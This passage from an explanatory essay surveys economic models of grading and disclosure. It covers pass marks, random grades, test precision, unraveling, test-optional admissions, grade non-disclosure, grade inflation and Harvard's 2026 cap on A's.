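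The reason is that students who fail now earn something. At the best pass mark, 0.61, students who fail have an average ability of 0.26 and those who pass 0.74, so a pass raises pay by 0.48. When employers paid for quality, a higher pass mark made a pass more valuable because graduates had done better work. Now it can do so only by changing which students pass.

In his earlier version, Xiao finds the exact condition under which the school should let employers tell every ability apart. If each further unit of quality costs the same as the last, virtual ability must rise with ability. This is Myerson's regularity condition, which comes from auction theory. Rayo (2013), in *Monopolistic Signal Provision*, had reached the same condition for schemes without randomness. With the quadratic costs used above, the condition differs slightly, but the classes with density 2a, 1 and 2(1 − a) all meet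 it.

The condition fails, for example, if the cost is q/a and the share of students with ability below a is √a, so half the class is below 0.25. Virtual ability is then 3a − 2√a, which falls until a reaches 1/9. The best scheme gives the less able half of the class one shared grade and separates everyone else. Compared with publishing everything, the less able half stops working and each student in the other half produces 0.010 more. Average quality rises only from 0.100 to 0.102, so the school would lose little by publishing everything.

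### Random grades on purpose

A school can also leave part of the grade to chance. It might keep the pass mark secret until after the exam, or publish detailed marks for a random sample of the students who pass. In the model where employers pay for quality, Xiao shows that such randomness can't raise average quality if higher abilities are always more common than lower ones, or if the density of ability is log-concave (its logarithm is concave). He also shows that lower censorship is still the best scheme for many other common single-peaked distributions, including the lognormal.

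Random grades help when low abilities are the most common and middling abilities are scarce compared with both low and high ones. In Xiao's scheme, students below a minimum quality fail. For the rest, the school publishes either their exact quality or only the word "pass", with a probability that depends on their quality. Employers who see a "pass" pay a wage equal to the average quality of the students who receive one.

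A student just above the minimum wants the plain pass, because it suggests better work than she has done. The school can reward her for improving by making the plain pass more likely as her quality rises. A student well above the average wants employers to see her exact mark, so the school rewards her for improving by making disclosure more likely. Disclosure is therefore most likely at the two ends of the scale. Employers on average pay only for the quality they get, so the school can't strengthen incentives for everyone, and students in the middle end up with weaker ones.

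In one example, abilities run from 0.01 to 1. Without randomness, the best minimum is 0.02, since the least able students won't produce more than that. With randomness, the school can raise the minimum to 0.038. A student who just meets it has about a one-in-six chance of a plain pass, worth 0.24, which makes the extra work worthwhile.

Average quality rises by only 0.37 percent in that example. Xiao finds a gain of 10.69 percent in another, where about two thirds of the students are bunched near the lowest ability and the rest are spread evenly up to the highest. Rodina and Farragut also give an example where randomness helps. A school would need to know the distribution of ability in some detail to get these gains, and would have to justify giving different grades to equally good work.

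### Why measurement error differs from pooling

Suppose an exam has a pass mark of 60. If the exam measures performance exactly, moving from 59 to 60 earns the whole reward for passing, and moving from 60 to 61 earns nothing. Now suppose luck can move a student's score by up to 10 marks in either direction, with every error equally likely. Each extra mark of true performance between 50 and 70 then adds 5 percentage points to her chance of passing.

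Pooling removes the reward for small improvements within a grade and concentrates it at the boundary. Measurement error spreads that reward around the boundary. A student who would have stopped at 60 may then aim higher to be safe, and one who would have given up may try in the hope of passing by luck. Because employers can no longer assume that everyone who passed did the same work, Xiao's argument that a pass reveals exact quality fails.

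When luck affects results, which grades it is best to merge depends on how effort changes the spread of outcomes. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (2020) distinguishes innovative work, where more effort makes very good and very bad results more likely, from maintenance, where more effort makes results more consistent. The best ratings for innovative work merge poor results, which protects people who take a risk and fail. The best ratings for maintenance merge good results and report poor ones in detail.

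### Lotteries above a threshold

Measurement error also affects whether an organizer should choose the best performers or draw lots among everyone who is good enough. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2026) studies this choice for a large group of equally able applicants.

Suppose a foundation can fund a quarter of its applicants, a grant is worth 1, and effort x costs x². If the foundation measures effort exactly and funds the best proposals, competition pushes the winners' effort up to 1, where its cost equals the value of the grant. The other three quarters make no effort, so average effort is 0.25. If the foundation instead draws lots among all applicants who reach 0.5, everyone is willing to reach that standard, because the cost of 0.25 equals the value of a one-in-four chance of a grant, and average effort doubles to 0.5.

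With enough measurement error, choosing the best performers becomes the better method. Error already softens the competition, so fewer applicants drop out, and a lottery would weaken incentives further. In this example, Valvassori Bolgè's formula favours the lottery until errors are large enough that they often almost double or halve the measured performance. (This assumes normally distributed errors in the logarithm of performance.)

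The British Academy awards some of its research grants by lottery among proposals that meet a quality threshold. The usual argument for such lotteries is that reviewers can't reliably rank similar proposals, but Valvassori Bolgè points out that a lottery raises effort most when reviewers can measure quality precisely. His result for noisy measurement applies to equally able applicants, however, so it doesn't settle what a funder should do when ability is private.

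### When a more precise test selects worse applicants

A more accurate test should help a college choose students, but it also makes the benefit of preparing more certain. Si and Zhou (2026), in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling*, show that the second effect can outweigh the first. In their model, preparation raises an applicant's score but teaches her nothing useful, and more able applicants find it easier. The college sees a score that combines preparation with luck and decides whom to admit.

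In their numerical example, abilities are evenly spread between 5 and 15. Admission is worth 1 to an applicant of ability a, and preparation e reduces her payoff by e/a. The college gains a − 11 from admitting her, so it wants to admit only applicants with ability above 11. If it could observe ability, it would gain an average of 0.8 per applicant.

Their equations imply that, for one of the two error distributions they plot, the college's average gain rises to about 0.46 as the test becomes more precise. At that point, applicants above 9.8 prepare. The gain then falls towards 0.28 as the error disappears, and by then everyone above 7.8 prepares and gets in. Once mistakes are rare, further precision prevents few of them, but it still encourages more weak applicants to prepare, and almost all who prepare get in.

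The college would do better with a higher bar, but applicants wouldn't believe it would stick to one. If only applicants above 11 prepared, most near misses would be strong applicants with bad luck, and the college would want to admit them too. Weaker applicants would foresee this and start preparing. Si and Zhou show that if the college can commit to its bar in advance, a more precise test always helps it. With almost no error, a bar of 11 would then attract only the applicants the college wants and bring its gain close to 0.8.

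Committing to a published pass mark can therefore be valuable even when the test is nearly perfect. Competition for a fixed number of places can also solve the problem, because a college that must choose one of two applicants will take the one with the higher score, whatever it promised beforehand. The problem also doesn't arise in a variant of the model where an applicant's reward rises smoothly with her estimated ability. In that variant, everyone works harder as the test becomes more precise, but the scores still become more informative. A precise test is thus a greater risk for a college making yes-or-no decisions than for an employer who can adjust wages in small steps.

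## Who takes the test and who reveals the result

Si and Zhou's applicants all take the test, and the college sees every score. Often, though, people can choose whether to take a test and whether to reveal the result. A language learner can skip the exam, a graduate can leave her marks off her CV, and an applicant to many American colleges can withhold her test score. The grading scheme determines how detailed a result is, but these choices also affect what employers learn and how much people gain from studying.

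### How silence unravels

Suppose an employer sees a grade only if the student shows it. Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, explained why students with poor grades may not be able to hide among the others by staying silent. In Milgrom's example, a salesman may hold back facts about a product but can't misstate them. In equilibrium the buyer assumes the worst about anything he leaves out, so he tells her everything.

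When students can choose whether to show employers their grades, disclosure can spread from the best students downward, which economists call *unraveling*. Suppose that A, B, C and D students are equally common and that their work is worth 90, 80, 70 and 60 to an employer. If nobody shows a grade, everyone earns the average of 75. The A students therefore show theirs to earn 90. The average for the silent students falls to 70, so the B students show their grades to earn 80. The average then falls to 65, so the C students reveal their grades too. Only the D students are left, and employers pay them 60 whether or not they show their grades.

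The argument has five premises:

- Students can prove their grades and can't fake better ones.
- Showing a grade costs nothing, and neither does getting one.
- Employers know that every student has a grade to show.
- Employers draw the right conclusion from silence.
- Each student decides for herself.

If all five hold, a school that leaves disclosure to its students gets the same effort as one that publishes every grade, because each student expects to be paid according to her own grade. Milgrom takes the product's quality as given, so his sales example leaves effort out. Unraveling also limits the use of coarse grades. If a school prints only letters on the transcript but gives students proof of their exact marks, the best A students will show their marks, and the others will then have to show theirs.

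Real institutions don't always behave this way. Luca and Smith (2014), in *Strategic Disclosure*, found that top business schools were the least likely to display their rankings on their websites. One possible reason is that a famous school has little to gain from a good ranking and might look insecure if it advertised one.

### When testing costs money

Unraveling stops early if people have to pay for a test. Harbaugh and Rasmusen use this to explain why a certifier whose only aim is to inform the public should still report coarse grades.

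Suppose quality is evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the test costs 0.4 in fees and trouble. The market pays each person its best estimate of her quality. If the certifier reports exact quality, a person of quality q gets q − 0.4 by applying. If everyone below some level x stays away, the market values them at their average, x/2. The person at x is indifferent when x − 0.4 = x/2, so x is 0.8 and only the top fifth apply. Someone of quality 0.7 stays away because she would get 0.3 by applying and gets 0.4 by not applying.

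Now suppose the certifier reports only whether quality is above 0.5. The market values people who pass at 0.75 and everyone else at 0.25. The difference of 0.5 is more than the fee, so everyone above 0.5 applies. The public no longer learns exactly how good the top fifth are, but it learns more about everyone else.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen measure what the public still doesn't know by the average squared gap between a person's true quality and the market's estimate. Without a test, this average is 0.083. They also consider an honors scheme, which gives a plain pass to people in the middle and reports exact quality for those at the top.

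| Scheme | Who applies | Remaining variance | Average fee per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quality | Above 0.8 | 0.043 | 0.08 |
| Pass mark at 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 0.021 | 0.20 |
| Pass mark at 0.4, exact quality above 0.8 | Above 0.4 | 0.011 | 0.24 |

With a fee below about 0.31, exact grades inform the public better than a plain pass mark because enough people apply, but the honors scheme does better than either. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that exact grading is never the most informative scheme when testing has a cost, whatever the distribution of quality. Starting from exact grades, the certifier can add a pass grade for a narrow group just below the people who already apply. The public had badly underestimated this group and now knows their quality almost exactly. To keep the group applying, the certifier may have to stop reporting exact quality for a few people just above it, but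 this loses very little information.

Exact grading can also attract no applicants. If high quality is common, with density 2q, the market values the average person at 2/3. Even someone of quality 1 then gains at most 1/3 by proving it, which is less than the fee of 0.4. A pass-fail test with a pass mark of up to 2/3 would still attract everyone whose quality is above the mark.

The last column of the table shows that people's average payoff falls from 0.42 under exact grades to 0.26 under the honors scheme. The market's estimates average 0.5 under every scheme, so better information doesn't raise people's total pay, but it does lead more of them to pay the fee. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's certifier ignores this loss. A certifier that cared about the people it tests might prefer to inform the public less.

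Eco-labels fit the theory. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary labels in OECD countries, and only five of those gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels did. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label certifies only that a product meets a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label shows how much energy it uses. Harbaugh and Rasmusen caution that governments may find it easier to make a label compulsory when the quality is easy to measure.

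Quality is fixed in this model, so it can't show how the schemes affect effort. But we can use the numbers above to see where a small improvement would raise a person's payoff if the market's estimates stayed the same. Under exact grades, people below 0.8 gain nothing by improving unless they get past 0.8. With the pass mark at 0.5, crossing it is worth 0.1 after the fee. Under the honors scheme, which is the most informative, crossing the pass mark is worth nothing because the fee equals the gain. Reaching 0.8 raises a person's net payoff from 0.2 to 0.4, which gives people just below that level a strong reason to work.

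### When employers don't know whether a result exists

A student can hide a bad result more easily if employers think she may not have a result at all. Suppose the test is free but half the students had no chance to take it, and employers can't tell which half. With quality again evenly spread between 0 and 1, students with a result below 0.41 keep quiet. Employers value a silent student at 0.41, because she may be an ordinary student without a result. If nine tenths of students had taken the test, only those with a result below 0.24 would keep quiet. If everyone could take it, employers would have no innocent explanation for silence, and silence would unravel again.

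The chance to hide a failure also encourages gambling. Suppose each student can write a safe essay worth 0.5 or an ambitious one that is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or nothing. Half the essays never get a mark, and employers don't know which. All students choose the ambitious essay. Those who fail say nothing, and employers value a silent student at 0.3. A student whose essay gets a mark can expect 0.6 from the ambitious essay, the average of 0.9 and 0.3, but only 0.5 from the safe one. The average essay is worth 0.45, less than if everyone had written the safe one.

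College applicants who retake a test and submit only their best score take advantage of the same uncertainty. In Kannan, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Best vs. All*, some students can afford to take the test twice and others only once, and the college can't tell them apart. Suppose the test identifies strong and weak students correctly 80 percent of the time, 40 percent of students are strong, and half of each group can retake it. If students report only their best score, the admission rates are as follows:

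| | One attempt | Two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong students | 80% | 96% |
| Weak students | 20% | 36% |

If the college requires all scores, it admits students based only on their first score, and the advantage disappears. The college learns nothing useful from a second score, given which students choose to retake the test. The share of strong students among those admitted rises from 68 to 73 percent.

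Retaking is common, especially among students with more educated parents. Kannan and colleagues cite figures from the ACT college entrance test showing that 62 percent of students with a parent educated beyond a bachelor's degree retook it, compared with 36 percent of students whose parents didn't attend college. Students in the model can't study, but in reality a second chance might lead some to prepare less for the first attempt and others to keep studying after a poor score.

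### A class that votes for silence

At several leading American business schools, students have agreed not to show their grades to employers. Federal law prevents a school from releasing grades without the student's permission, so students can decide this among themselves. Gottlieb and Smetters (2011), in *Grade Non-Disclosure*, ask who would vote for such a norm and how it affects studying.

In their model, studying raises a student's productivity at a cost to her. If employers see grades, they pay each student what she is worth, so she studies whenever the gain exceeds the cost. If they don't see grades, they pay everyone the class average and nobody studies. (The authors use "no studying" to mean whatever students would do without a reward.)

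Suppose that in a class of five, studying raises a student's wage by $15,000 and takes effort that is as bad for her as losing $5,000.

| Wage without studying, if employers know her ability | Payoff if grades are shown | Payoff if grades are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90 | 105 |
| 85 | 95 | 105 |
| 90 | 100 | 105 |
| 110 | 120 | 105 |
| 160 | 170 | 105 |

Three of the five students vote to hide grades, although this lowers the class's total payoff from 575 to 525. The median student casts the deciding vote. With grades hidden, she gives up the net gain of 10 from studying but receives the average wage, which the ablest student raises to 15 above what the median student would earn without studying. In general, a majority votes to hide grades if mean ability exceeds median ability by more than the net gain from studying.

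This explains why the norm might exist only at selective schools. If every ability in the table were half as large, the mean would exceed the median by only 7.5, and the class would vote to show its grades. Gottlieb and Smetters argue that the gap between mean and median tends to be larger at more selective schools. When they wrote, most of the top 15 business schools had a non-disclosure norm, and none of those ranked from 20 to 50 did. They add that studying for class helps future doctors, lawyers and accountants prepare for the professional exams they must pass. Studying is therefore less of a burden for these students, and they have less to gain from hiding their grades.

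The model assumes that the vote binds everyone, so it doesn't explain why the norm survives. The most able student in the table could raise her payoff by showing her grades, and nondisclosure should then unravel. American students may legally show their grades, but Gottlieb and Smetters report that they generally don't, and that employers at these schools typically don't ask. Some schools have enforced nondisclosure. Harvard Business School disciplined students who broke the rule, but had dropped the requirement by 2005. INSEAD's policy also covered recruiters.

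The voting results are also hard to square with the model. About 95 percent of Wharton students approved the norm each year, but in the model nearly everyone with above-average ability should oppose it. Able students may have reasons to support the norm that the simple model leaves out. In a version with many possible levels of effort, students who show their grades study more than is efficient, so even some able students might be glad to end the competition. When Cornell's business students adopted the policy in 2018, Poets&Quants quoted a careers official who hoped it would encourage collaboration and help students step outside their comfort zones.

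The evidence on effort agrees with the model. Gottlieb and Smetters cite a report that time spent on academic work at Wharton fell by 22 percent in the first four years of non-disclosure. That figure compares different years, so other changes may have contributed. *Making the Grade (But Not Disclosing It)* compares students under non-disclosure with similar students who were not, and finds that academic effort in a given course fell by about 4.9 percent. It also finds that grades were less closely linked to how desirable a graduate's employer was under non-disclosure. In that paper's model, students can put effort into other activities that signal the same abilities, so total work may have fallen less than studying did.

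Schools have tried to restore effort without publishing grades. In 1998 Wharton's faculty voted to dismiss students who finished in the bottom tenth in too many courses. By Gottlieb and Smetters's reasoning, this rule increases students' support for keeping grades secret. If it forces the weakest student in the table to study, the average wage rises to 108, and the median student benefits without studying. An award for the best student reduces that support, because it lets employers pick out the ablest student. The other four are then worth only 91 on average if they don't study, and the median student would rather show her grades.

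### Why a college lets applicants withhold scores

Before the pandemic, a third of the more than 900 colleges that use the Common Application, a shared application form, let applicants choose whether to submit a test score. Colleges often say this helps them admit a more diverse class. Dessein, Frankel and Kartik (2025), in *The Test-Optional Puzzle*, point out that a college could admit such a class even if it required scores, because it can give them as little weight as it likes.

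Their proof starts with any policy that makes scores optional. The college could instead require every score, ask each applicant whether she would have submitted hers, and ignore the score if she says no. Applicants then have the same chances of admission and the same reasons to study as before, so the college can't do worse by requiring scores. This holds even if some applicants find it harder to prepare than others in ways the college can't see. The proof doesn't show whether optional scores raise or lower effort, only that a college can get the same effort when it requires them.

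The argument fails if taking the test is costly, as it was for Harbaugh and Rasmusen's applicants. Requiring a score may then keep good applicants away. Dessein and colleagues consider this cost small outside a pandemic, since the SAT takes about three hours and low-income students can have the $60 fee waived. They accept that students may disagree.

In *Test-Optional Admissions* (Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, 2024), the college may also choose not to see scores in order to avoid criticism. Suppose scores are evenly spread from 0 to 100 and the public thinks the college should admit everyone above 40 and nobody else. Admitting an applicant with a score of 30 then brings the college 10 units of public disapproval, and rejecting one with a score of 60 brings it 20. If nobody sees the scores, the public judges the decision by the average score of the applicants concerned.

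| What the college wants | Disapproval if scores are public | Disapproval if scores are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| To admit everyone | 8 | 0 |
| To reject everyone | 18 | 10 |
| To admit those above 60 | 2 | 0, if only those below 60 hide them |

In the last case, the public knows that applicants who withhold their scores average 30, so it agrees that the college should reject them. It would have admitted those who scored between 40 and 60, but it can't tell which ones they are.

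Disclosure doesn't unravel here because the college commits in advance to treat a missing score as a particular number. If it instead judged missing scores by the applicants who withhold them, the best of those applicants would always do better to submit, until everyone did. If it promised to treat a missing score like the average submitted one, the applicants with the lowest submitted scores would withhold them, until nobody submitted. In the 2022–23 season, 43 percent of Common Application users didn't submit a score, which suggests that many applicants believe colleges' promises.

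Optional scores help some applicants and hurt others. If the college likes a group more than the public does, such as talented fencers, it may admit all of them without looking at their scores. For another group, the college may want to admit only applicants above 55, while the public would accept anyone above 25. If scores are public and the college gives both views equal weight, it compromises on a cutoff of 40. If scores are optional, it can treat a missing score as 50 and reject everyone who withholds one. The applicants who withhold score below 50 and average 25, so the public doesn't object to rejecting them. This raises the cutoff to 50, closer to what the college wanted, and applicants between 40 and 50 lose their places.

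Applicants can also misjudge how a college will interpret a missing score. Dartmouth reinstated its test requirement in 2024, partly because some applicants had withheld scores that would have helped them. Bruce Sacerdote, a Dartmouth professor, said that submitting them might have tripled an applicant's chance of admission.

Applicants in this model can't study to change their scores. If they could, the fencers would still have no reason to study, because the test can't affect their admission. In the other group, making scores optional would work like raising a pass mark from 40 to 50, so some applicants would study harder and others would give up.

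## Why schools and teachers choose vague or generous grades

A school may care more about getting its graduates hired than about how hard they study. Suppose that 30 of its 100 students are good, and that employers hire anyone who is at least 50 percent likely to be good. Employers hire 30 graduates if the school gives A's only to the good students, but nobody if it gives everyone an A, because each graduate is then only 30 percent likely to be good.

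The school can do better by giving A's to all 30 good students and to 30 of the other 70. Half of the A students are then good, which is enough for employers to hire all 60, even though they know the grading rule.

These generous grades reduce the reward for becoming good. Under honest grading, becoming good raises a student's chance of an A from zero to one. Under the generous rule, she already has a 3/7 chance without becoming good, so her chance rises by only 4/7.

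Suppose a job is worth 3 to each student, and the private cost of becoming good is spread evenly between 0 and 10. Under honest grading, the 30 percent of students with a cost below 3 become good. If the school also gave A's to 3/7 of the students who did not become good, only 17 percent would become good, and employers would no longer hire on the basis of an A. The school can therefore give A's to at most 28 percent of the students who are not good. It then places 43 percent of its students in jobs, up from 30 percent under honest grading, but only 22 percent become good.

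In this example, employers know the grading rule and the quality of the students, there are enough jobs for everyone who meets the standard, and the school keeps to its rule. Other models change these assumptions and give different reasons for vague or generous grades.

### When good jobs are scarce

Robert Gordon directed graduate placement in economics at Northwestern University. When recruiters asked him for the three best people, he offered the names of the six best. *Information Disclosure and Unraveling in Matching Markets* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2010) explains why a school might do this even if employers interpret its transcripts correctly. In the model, the number of jobs and the wages are fixed, and the graduates who look most able get the most desirable jobs. Each school wants the best average placement for its own students.

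In one of their examples, half of the schools have students with abilities spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the other half have students with abilities spread evenly from 0 to 50. The desirability of jobs is also spread evenly from 0 to 100. If every school reveals each student's ability, a student of ability 30 gets a job of desirability 45, and a student of ability 70 gets one of 85. If a single school instead gives these two students identical transcripts, employers value each at 50, which is enough for a job of desirability 75. The pair's average placement rises from 65 to 75.

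The school gains because so many students are below 50. In that range, looking one point more able moves a student past many rivals and improves her job by 1.5 points, compared with only half a point above 50. Blurring the transcripts therefore helps the weaker student more than it hurts the stronger one. If one of the stronger schools hides its grades completely, its average placement rises from 62.5 to 75.

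The gain shrinks when other schools do the same. In equilibrium, the stronger schools blur their transcripts until an extra point of apparent ability is worth the same everywhere, and no graduate's apparent ability is above 75. Their average placement is then 66.7, and the weaker schools' average falls from 37.5 to 33.3.

The result reverses if able students are plentiful. Competition is then strongest at the top, and schools do best by revealing everything. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium if all employers can adjust their wages, because pay then rises more and more steeply with ability. The case for vague transcripts depends on a fixed supply of desirable positions whose pay doesn't adjust, such as places at medical schools or judicial clerkships.

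A rule that forced schools to reveal everything might not keep employers fully informed, because some would hire before the grades were in. A student at one of the stronger schools has an expected ability of 50 before she has any grades, and her expected placement is 62.5 if she waits for a fully revealing transcript. An employer offering a job of desirability 70 would get a graduate of ability 47 by waiting. If they sign early, the student gets a better job than she could expect later, and the employer gets a student of higher expected ability. Ostrovsky and Schwarz point out that judges used to interview law students when only a third of their grades were available.

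Ability is fixed in this model, but Ostrovsky and Schwarz add that vague transcripts would probably make some students work less. They think the loss may be small because those students also avoid the burden of the extra work.

### When employers can't tell good students from easy grades

Chan, Li and Suen (2005), in *A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation*, assume that employers see how many A's a school gives but not how many good students it has, so they can't tell whether a year with many A's reflects strong students or lenient grading. The school can't commit to grading honestly, and it cares more about the pay of its good students than the pay of the others.

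Suppose that one year in four is strong and the rest are weak, and that 60 percent of students are good in a strong year and 30 percent in a weak one. A good student is worth 100 to an employer and any other student 40. The school gives A's to either 60 or 30 percent of the class, and puts three times as much weight on a good student's pay as on another student's.

If employers expected the school to grade honestly every year, they would pay 100 for every A. The school could then give A's to 60 percent of the class in a weak year, and all of those students would be paid 100. Employers foresee this, so they pay less for an A in any year with many A's. Under the formulas of Chan and colleagues, the school inflates grades in a third of weak years. Half of the years with many A's are then honestly graded, and an A in any year with many A's is worth 85.

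At that wage, the school has nothing to gain by inflating more or less often. In a weak year, inflation lowers the pay of each of the 30 good students by 15, a loss the school counts three times. It also raises the pay of 30 other students from 40 to 85, which exactly offsets that loss.

The school is worse off than if it could commit to honest grading. It gains nothing from inflation in weak years, and its good students earn 85 instead of 100 in strong years. Printing the class average on transcripts wouldn't help, because employers in this model already know how many A's the school gives.

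A school could instead promise to give the same share of A's every year, which is easier for outsiders to check than honesty. The table shows the school's average payoff per student, counting good students' pay two or three times:

| Weight on good students' pay | Honest grading | No commitment | A's for 30% every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times | 137.5 | 130.8 | 129.5 |
| Twice | 100.0 | 94.0 | 96.0 |

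A fixed share of A's forces the school to give B's to half of its good students in strong years. This is worth it only if the school would otherwise inflate grades often. With a weight of two, it would inflate them in two thirds of weak years.

Grade inflation can also spread between schools. If schools tend to have strong students in the same years, employers who see many A's at one school find it easier to believe that another school's A's are deserved. One school's leniency therefore gives other schools more reason to be lenient.

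### When schools compete on quality

Vague grades may also have a benefit. In *Grade Inflation and Education Quality* (Boleslavsky and Cotton, 2012), schools choose how much to invest in teaching before they set their grading rules. Two schools each produce one graduate, and an employer hires the one who seems more likely to be good. A school's quality q is the chance that its graduate is good. The employer knows both schools' qualities and grading rules.

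If quality costs each school q², with the job worth 1 to the school that fills it, the results are:

| | Quality of each school | Chance that the employer hires a good graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate grades | 0.25 | 44% |
| Schools choose their grading rules | 0.50 | 67% |
| Accurate grades, quality fixed at 0.50 | 0.50 | 75% |

Vague grades make the employer's choice worse when school quality is fixed. But when schools choose their quality, vague grades lead them to improve their teaching, which helps the employer more than the lost information hurts.

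Schools invest more when grades are vague because falling behind a rival then hurts a school more. Suppose one school has a quality of 0.5 and its rival 0.25. With accurate grades, the rival's graduate gets the job 37.5 percent of the time. If both schools choose how to grade, the better school blurs its grades so that even its weak graduates may look promising. The rival can make half of its graduates look equally good only by revealing that the other half are weak, so its chance falls to 25 percent.

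The schools themselves don't benefit from the extra investment, because each still places its graduate in the job half the time but spends four times as much on quality. The employer's gain disappears if the schools are too unequal. If quality costs one school 25 times as much as the other, the better school invests slightly less under vague grades than under accurate ones, and the employer's chance of hiring a good graduate falls from 26 to 24 percent.

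Vague grades weakened the incentive to improve in the opening example, but here they strengthen it. This is because employers can see a school's investment and think better of all its graduates, whereas they can't see how hard an individual student has worked. Boleslavsky and Cotton argue in a later article on their research that better teaching may also lead students to study more, if it makes studying more productive. The benefit depends on employers noticing when a school improves, so a school has less reason to invest if its reputation changes slowly.

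### Why teachers are lenient

These models treat a school as a single decision-maker, but teachers set most grades. The American Economic Association noted in *Should schools implement tougher grading standards?* (2015) that Boleslavsky and Cotton leave out professors' wish for good evaluations from students. Teachers may also want to fill their classes.

Gans and Kominers (2026) show in *What Does A Grade Mean?* how adjusting grades for course difficulty can remove one reason to be lenient. The method relies on students who take several courses. Suppose Ann scores 80 in statistics and 90 in film, which suggests that film is 10 points easier. Ben scores 82 in statistics and Cara scores 88 in film. Cara has the higher mark, but subtracting 10 points from the film marks puts her at 78, behind Ben.

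If the film teacher adds 5 points to every mark, Ann gets 95 and Cara 93. Film then appears to be 15 points easier than statistics, so Cara's adjusted mark is still 78. Since choosing the lenient teacher doesn't raise students' adjusted marks, the teacher can't use high marks to attract them.

Even with the adjustment, a teacher may still grade leniently to get better evaluations or avoid complaints. The adjustment also assumes that one number can describe a student's ability, but Ann may have more talent for film. Without a common standard, letter grades can't show whether a course has easy material or a generous teacher. And if Ann and Cara both already have the top grade, extra generosity doesn't change their grades.

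### Penalizing teachers or informing students

Teachers can grade very differently even when their courses cover the same material. In spring 2025, one instructor of introductory microeconomics at North Carolina State University gave A's to 17 percent of students, and another gave them to more than 80 percent. Morrill (2026), in *Degrading the Grade*, asks why this happens when teachers have similar students and know the best standard.

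In Morrill's model, a lenient teacher gets better evaluations and more students. Some teachers want a large class and others a small one. Marking is easiest when nearly everyone gets the same result, because there are few borderline cases. A sense of duty pulls each teacher back toward the best standard. The result is

share of A's = best share + (bias ÷ restraint),

where bias combines the teacher's feelings about evaluations and class size, and restraint is her sense of duty minus an allowance for the burden of marking. A department may have the right average even if almost none of its teachers grade correctly.

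Morrill proposes a penalty that grows with a teacher's distance from the department average. Suppose that without the penalty, three teachers would give A's to 20, 50 and 80 percent of their students. If the penalty is quadratic and as strong as the teachers' own reluctance to give more A's, they give 35, 50 and 65 percent instead. The average stays at 50 because the strict teacher raises their share of A's by as much as the lenient teacher lowers theirs. If the average was too generous before, it still is. But students benefit from more consistent grading as long as each further step from the best standard does at least as much harm as the one before.

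The penalty for small departures from the average has to be mild. If it is too harsh, teachers may all settle on the same wrong standard, such as an A for everyone. Morrill therefore proposes tolerating differences within a band around the average.

Publishing the same grade distributions to students can have the opposite effect. Suppose the best share of A's is 50 percent. A teacher who wants more students gives A's to 60 percent of the class, and one who wants fewer gives them to 40 percent. If publication doubles the effect of leniency on enrolment, the two teachers move to 70 and 30 percent, and the gap between them doubles.

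Morrill's result assumes that teachers who care about evaluations are no more likely than others to dislike large classes. If they were more likely to, publication could narrow the gap. For example, a new lecturer who gives high grades to protect her evaluations, but doesn't want more students, would grade more strictly if those grades started to attract them.

The evidence supports only parts of the argument. Morrill cites a study of Cornell University in which students moved to lenient courses after the university published median grades, but teachers didn't change their grading. After teachers at Occidental College received reports comparing their grades with their colleagues', the strict graders became more generous and the generous ones didn't change, so the differences narrowed but the average didn't fall.

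### Harvard's cap on A's

In October 2025, Harvard's Office of Undergraduate Education reported that 60 percent of the college's grades were A's, up from 24 percent in 2005. In May 2026, the faculty voted to limit A's in each course to 20 percent of the class plus four students, starting in fall 2027.

| Class size | Maximum number of A's | Share of class |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 6 | 60% |
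| 25 | 9 | 36% |
| 100 | 24 | 24% |
| 400 | 84 | 21% |

The four extra A's let a seminar of 10 students keep giving A's at the current college-wide rate. A class of 100 that now gives A's at that rate will have to cut them from 60 to 24. The formula may also make small classes more attractive to students who want an A.

Supporters of a cap on A's argue that grades no longer serve their purpose. The Harvard report described current practices as "failing to perform the key functions of grading." The economist Olivier Blanchard compared teachers to firms that each gain an advantage by raising their prices relative to others but together cause inflation. A teacher who became stricter alone would risk losing students, whereas a cap applies to all teachers at once. A cap is also easy to check, the advantage Chan and colleagues see in a fixed share of A's.

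Critics reply that a cap discards information when a class is full of excellent students. Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Informative Grading Requires Cross-Course Comparability*, add that a cap makes the meaning of a grade depend more on who else took the course. Kominers teaches at Harvard and took part in the debate there. The calculation based on the model of Chan and colleagues shows how large this drawback can be, since a fixed share was worse for the school than occasional inflation when the school put a high weight on its good students.

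A cap also doesn't make grades finer in the technical sense, because it moves a boundary instead of adding one. In a class of 100, it moves the lower boundary of the A group from 60th place to 24th. Employers can then identify the top 24 students, but if the other 36 join students who already get the next grade down, employers can no longer tell those two groups apart. The incentive to compete for an A shifts from students near 60th place to those near 24th.

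Morrill objects that a cap requires administrators to know the right level, which may have changed since 2005. But by his own measure, a cap could make grading much more consistent. If the two instructors in North Carolina each had 100 students, Harvard's formula would cut the gap between them from more than 60 percentage points to about 7. All of the change would come from the lenient instructor, so the average would fall. Students would benefit only if the new standard was close enough to the best one.

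Harvard may also put its own graduates at a disadvantage by acting alone. In Boleslavsky and Cotton's model, switching to accurate grading hurts the better school if the quality of both schools is fixed. In Ostrovsky and Schwarz's model, stronger schools also lose by revealing more whenever good jobs are scarce and weaker students are plentiful. Students at Wellesley College feared that employers would misread their grades under a similar policy. Their fear seems reasonable, since hiring managers favoured candidates with A's over otherwise identical candidates with B's. Princeton dropped its grade deflation policy in 2014, partly because students complained about competition and stress.

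Gans and Kominers would rather have universities control the average grade in each course and publish information about how difficult it is. Teachers could still spread grades widely within a course. A fixed target for the average would also penalize an unusually strong class. A university could adjust for this as Morrill suggests for his own penalty, by comparing each section's grades with those the same students earn in other courses.

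## When less effort leaves students better off

Harvard's cap will probably make some students work harder for an A. Whether that is good for them depends on what the extra work achieves. Learning statistics gives a student something she can use after the exam, but practising how to rule out wrong answers on a multiple-choice test may only move her past a classmate. If they both spend an hour practising, their ranks stay the same and each has lost an hour.

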